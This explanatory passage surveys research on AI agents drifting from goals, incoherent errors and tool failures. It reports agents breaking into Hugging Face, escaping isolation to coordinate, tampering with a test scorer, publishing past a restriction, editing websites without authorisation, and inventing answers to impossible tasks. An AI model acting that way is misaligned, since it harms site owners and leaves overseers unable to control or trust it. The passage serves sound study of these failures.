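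A further test separated goal from skill more clearly. Each agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Nearly every agent followed one goal or the other perfectly, so those that failed to switch had not lost their trading skill. However, they may have overlooked the edit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did switch with extended reasoning.

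The researchers also built a simulated emergency room in which the agents had to prioritise insured patients over uninsured ones. Critically ill patients could die while they waited, and messages urged the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions, and they recovered from another agent's drift more easily than in the trading task. Drift measures departure from the instructions, which is not always departure from the values that developers tried to instil. An agent that treated the sickest first would have received a high drift score, although its developers might well have preferred what it did.

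### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Another approach is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

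incoherence = variance / error

Suppose three delivery robots each make many runs in the corridor with the red door on square 5.

| Where the robot leaves the parcel | Average square | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always square 10 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Square 1 or 9, equally often | 5 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Square 6 or 10, equally often | 8 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

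The first robot looks as if it is pursuing a wrong goal, and the second looks confused.

The researchers adapted this split to science questions, programming tasks and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were all more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were still much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one model. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling rather than the cause of its incoherence.

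Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the larger networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

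Incoherence can rise even as a model becomes more accurate and less erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 20 to 67 per cent.

### Is bias a fair stand-in for a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will usually be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. This prediction depends on how well bias corresponds to wrong goals and variance to incoherence.

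A missing skill can cause bias. The robot with the black-and-white camera leaves every parcel at the blank wall because it cannot recognise a red door, and a model that learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time. A wrong goal can also cause variance. A model that mixed an intended and an unintended policy, as the Alice-and-Bob model mixed its two characters, would produce scattered results even if it behaved coherently within each run. The third robot in the table might be an example.

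The choice of tasks matters more, because most had known right answers and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for them were not meaningfully wrong. The researchers also did not try to separate a proxy from the intended goal. A CoinRun agent tested only on levels with the coin at the end would show almost no bias by this measure, whatever it had learned to pursue. The researchers worry that where the training objective is flawed, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

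Their findings give one reason to expect goals and skills to fail together on long tasks. Pursuing any goal over hundreds of steps takes skill, so an agent that becomes erratic won't effectively pursue either the intended goal or a wrong one. As agents get better at long tasks, this gives less protection against their pursuing a wrong goal.

### When the tools change

Deployed agents also have to cope with changes in their tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools to look up places and do calculations. One version learned by imitating correct examples and another by reinforcement learning. Both did almost perfectly in familiar conditions. The researchers then changed the requests, the tools, the tools' responses or the subject area.

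Skills degraded unevenly. The imitation-trained and reinforcement-trained agents both handled simple format changes. When a tool returned an instruction to use a different tool, the imitation-trained agent often carried on as if the first tool had worked, while the reinforcement-trained agent usually switched. Both did badly when two tools had to run in the opposite order from training.

In the most revealing test, a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, so the task was impossible. The imitation-trained agent ignored the error and gave an answer. The reinforcement-trained agent typically acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer. It had kept the skill of noticing the problem, but it behaved as if its goal were to produce an answer, whether or not it was correct. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed as if every training problem were solvable.

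They then added different kinds of examples to the imitation training. The first three columns of numbers show the change in accuracy relative to familiar conditions, in percentage points, and the last shows how often the agent correctly reported that a task was impossible.

| Examples added to training | Familiar tool now forbidden | Told to use another tool | Tools in reverse order | Admits task is impossible |
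|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected responses from tools | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors, followed by a refusal | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tool names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on examples of refusal almost eliminated invented answers but did little to improve the agent's other skills. Training on examples of unexpected responses taught it to change tools but not to admit when it had failed. As with the coin in CoinRun, the agent's skill and its conduct depended on different parts of the training data. But the agent may have learned only to refuse after a certain kind of error, which is much narrower than honesty.

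### Agents with an impossible test

A much larger case of agents facing impossible tasks occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

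Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a program by exploiting one specified weakness. The test's designers say this is impossible for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their skills remained good enough to run joint projects for days, and METR thinks they achieved things together that a single agent could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

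The agents probably did not simply misread their instructions. Under those instructions, only the specified weakness counted, and the agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that the user had authorised access only to the target server. A few limited what they did on ethical grounds, and at least one refused to take part. However, requests from other agents may have seemed like instructions, since OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings.

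Over-persistence explains more of the agents' behavior, but not all of it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes company reports that put much of the blame for this and similar incidents on operational mistakes and on tasks so hard that they led agents to cheat. An agent that was merely too persistent in its assigned task would have kept looking for a way to exploit the specified weakness. These agents put much of their effort into making a false solution look genuine to the program that scored the test. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts.

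"Pass the test" therefore describes the agents' behaviour better than "solve the task". They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents already had codes that the scorer would have accepted. So their conduct depended on their beliefs about the scorer, and the reward-seeking experiments on o3 set out to measure this kind of dependence. But "pass the test" does not describe all of the agents. Some knowingly risked failing their own test to gather information for the others, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do.

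More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were already active on the message board joined the attack. This consistency looks more like bias than scatter, but it is weaker evidence than 533 independent runs would be, because the agents were reading one another's messages.

This was goal misgeneralization only if the reward in training was correct, and outsiders have not seen that training. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, but it notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cheating earned reward in training, the reward was incorrect, and the July test may not have differed much from training.

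The evidence about motives is also imperfect, because an AI system sorted the agents' reasons and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found that the reasoning of a newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

### Persistence, forgetting and unreported cases

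Other incidents fit different explanations. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI model that found an improvement while working on a public programming benchmark. OpenAI had told it to report its results only in an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked for public submissions. The model got around a restriction and published its work. The conflicting instructions may have misled it at first, but it spent about an hour getting past the restriction, which suggests it was too persistent in trying to finish the job. Earlier models had failed at the same step and given up. They may have had the same tendency without the skill to act on it, in which case the gain in skill exposed an existing problem.

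Better skills sometimes improve conduct. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. An agent that has forgotten a restriction can behave just like one that disregards it. In this case, memory for instructions and good conduct had been failing together.

Many cases become public with too little information to tell these explanations apart. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident because it considered it similar to others it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers then found unauthorised activity on several more websites, seemingly by OpenAI's agents. Posts on a website show what an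 agent did, but not what its instructions were or why it departed from them.

Incident lists also favour failures in which the agent stays competent. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. An agent that gets confused and stops would score nothing. Suppose that in 10,000 long tasks, agents lose track of the task in 900 and competently overstep their limits in 100. A list of only those 100 would suggest that agents always keep their skills when their behaviour goes wrong, although 90 per cent of the failures were failures of skill. As with the published video-game failures, readers also can't work out a failure rate from such a list unless they know how many tasks the agents attempted.
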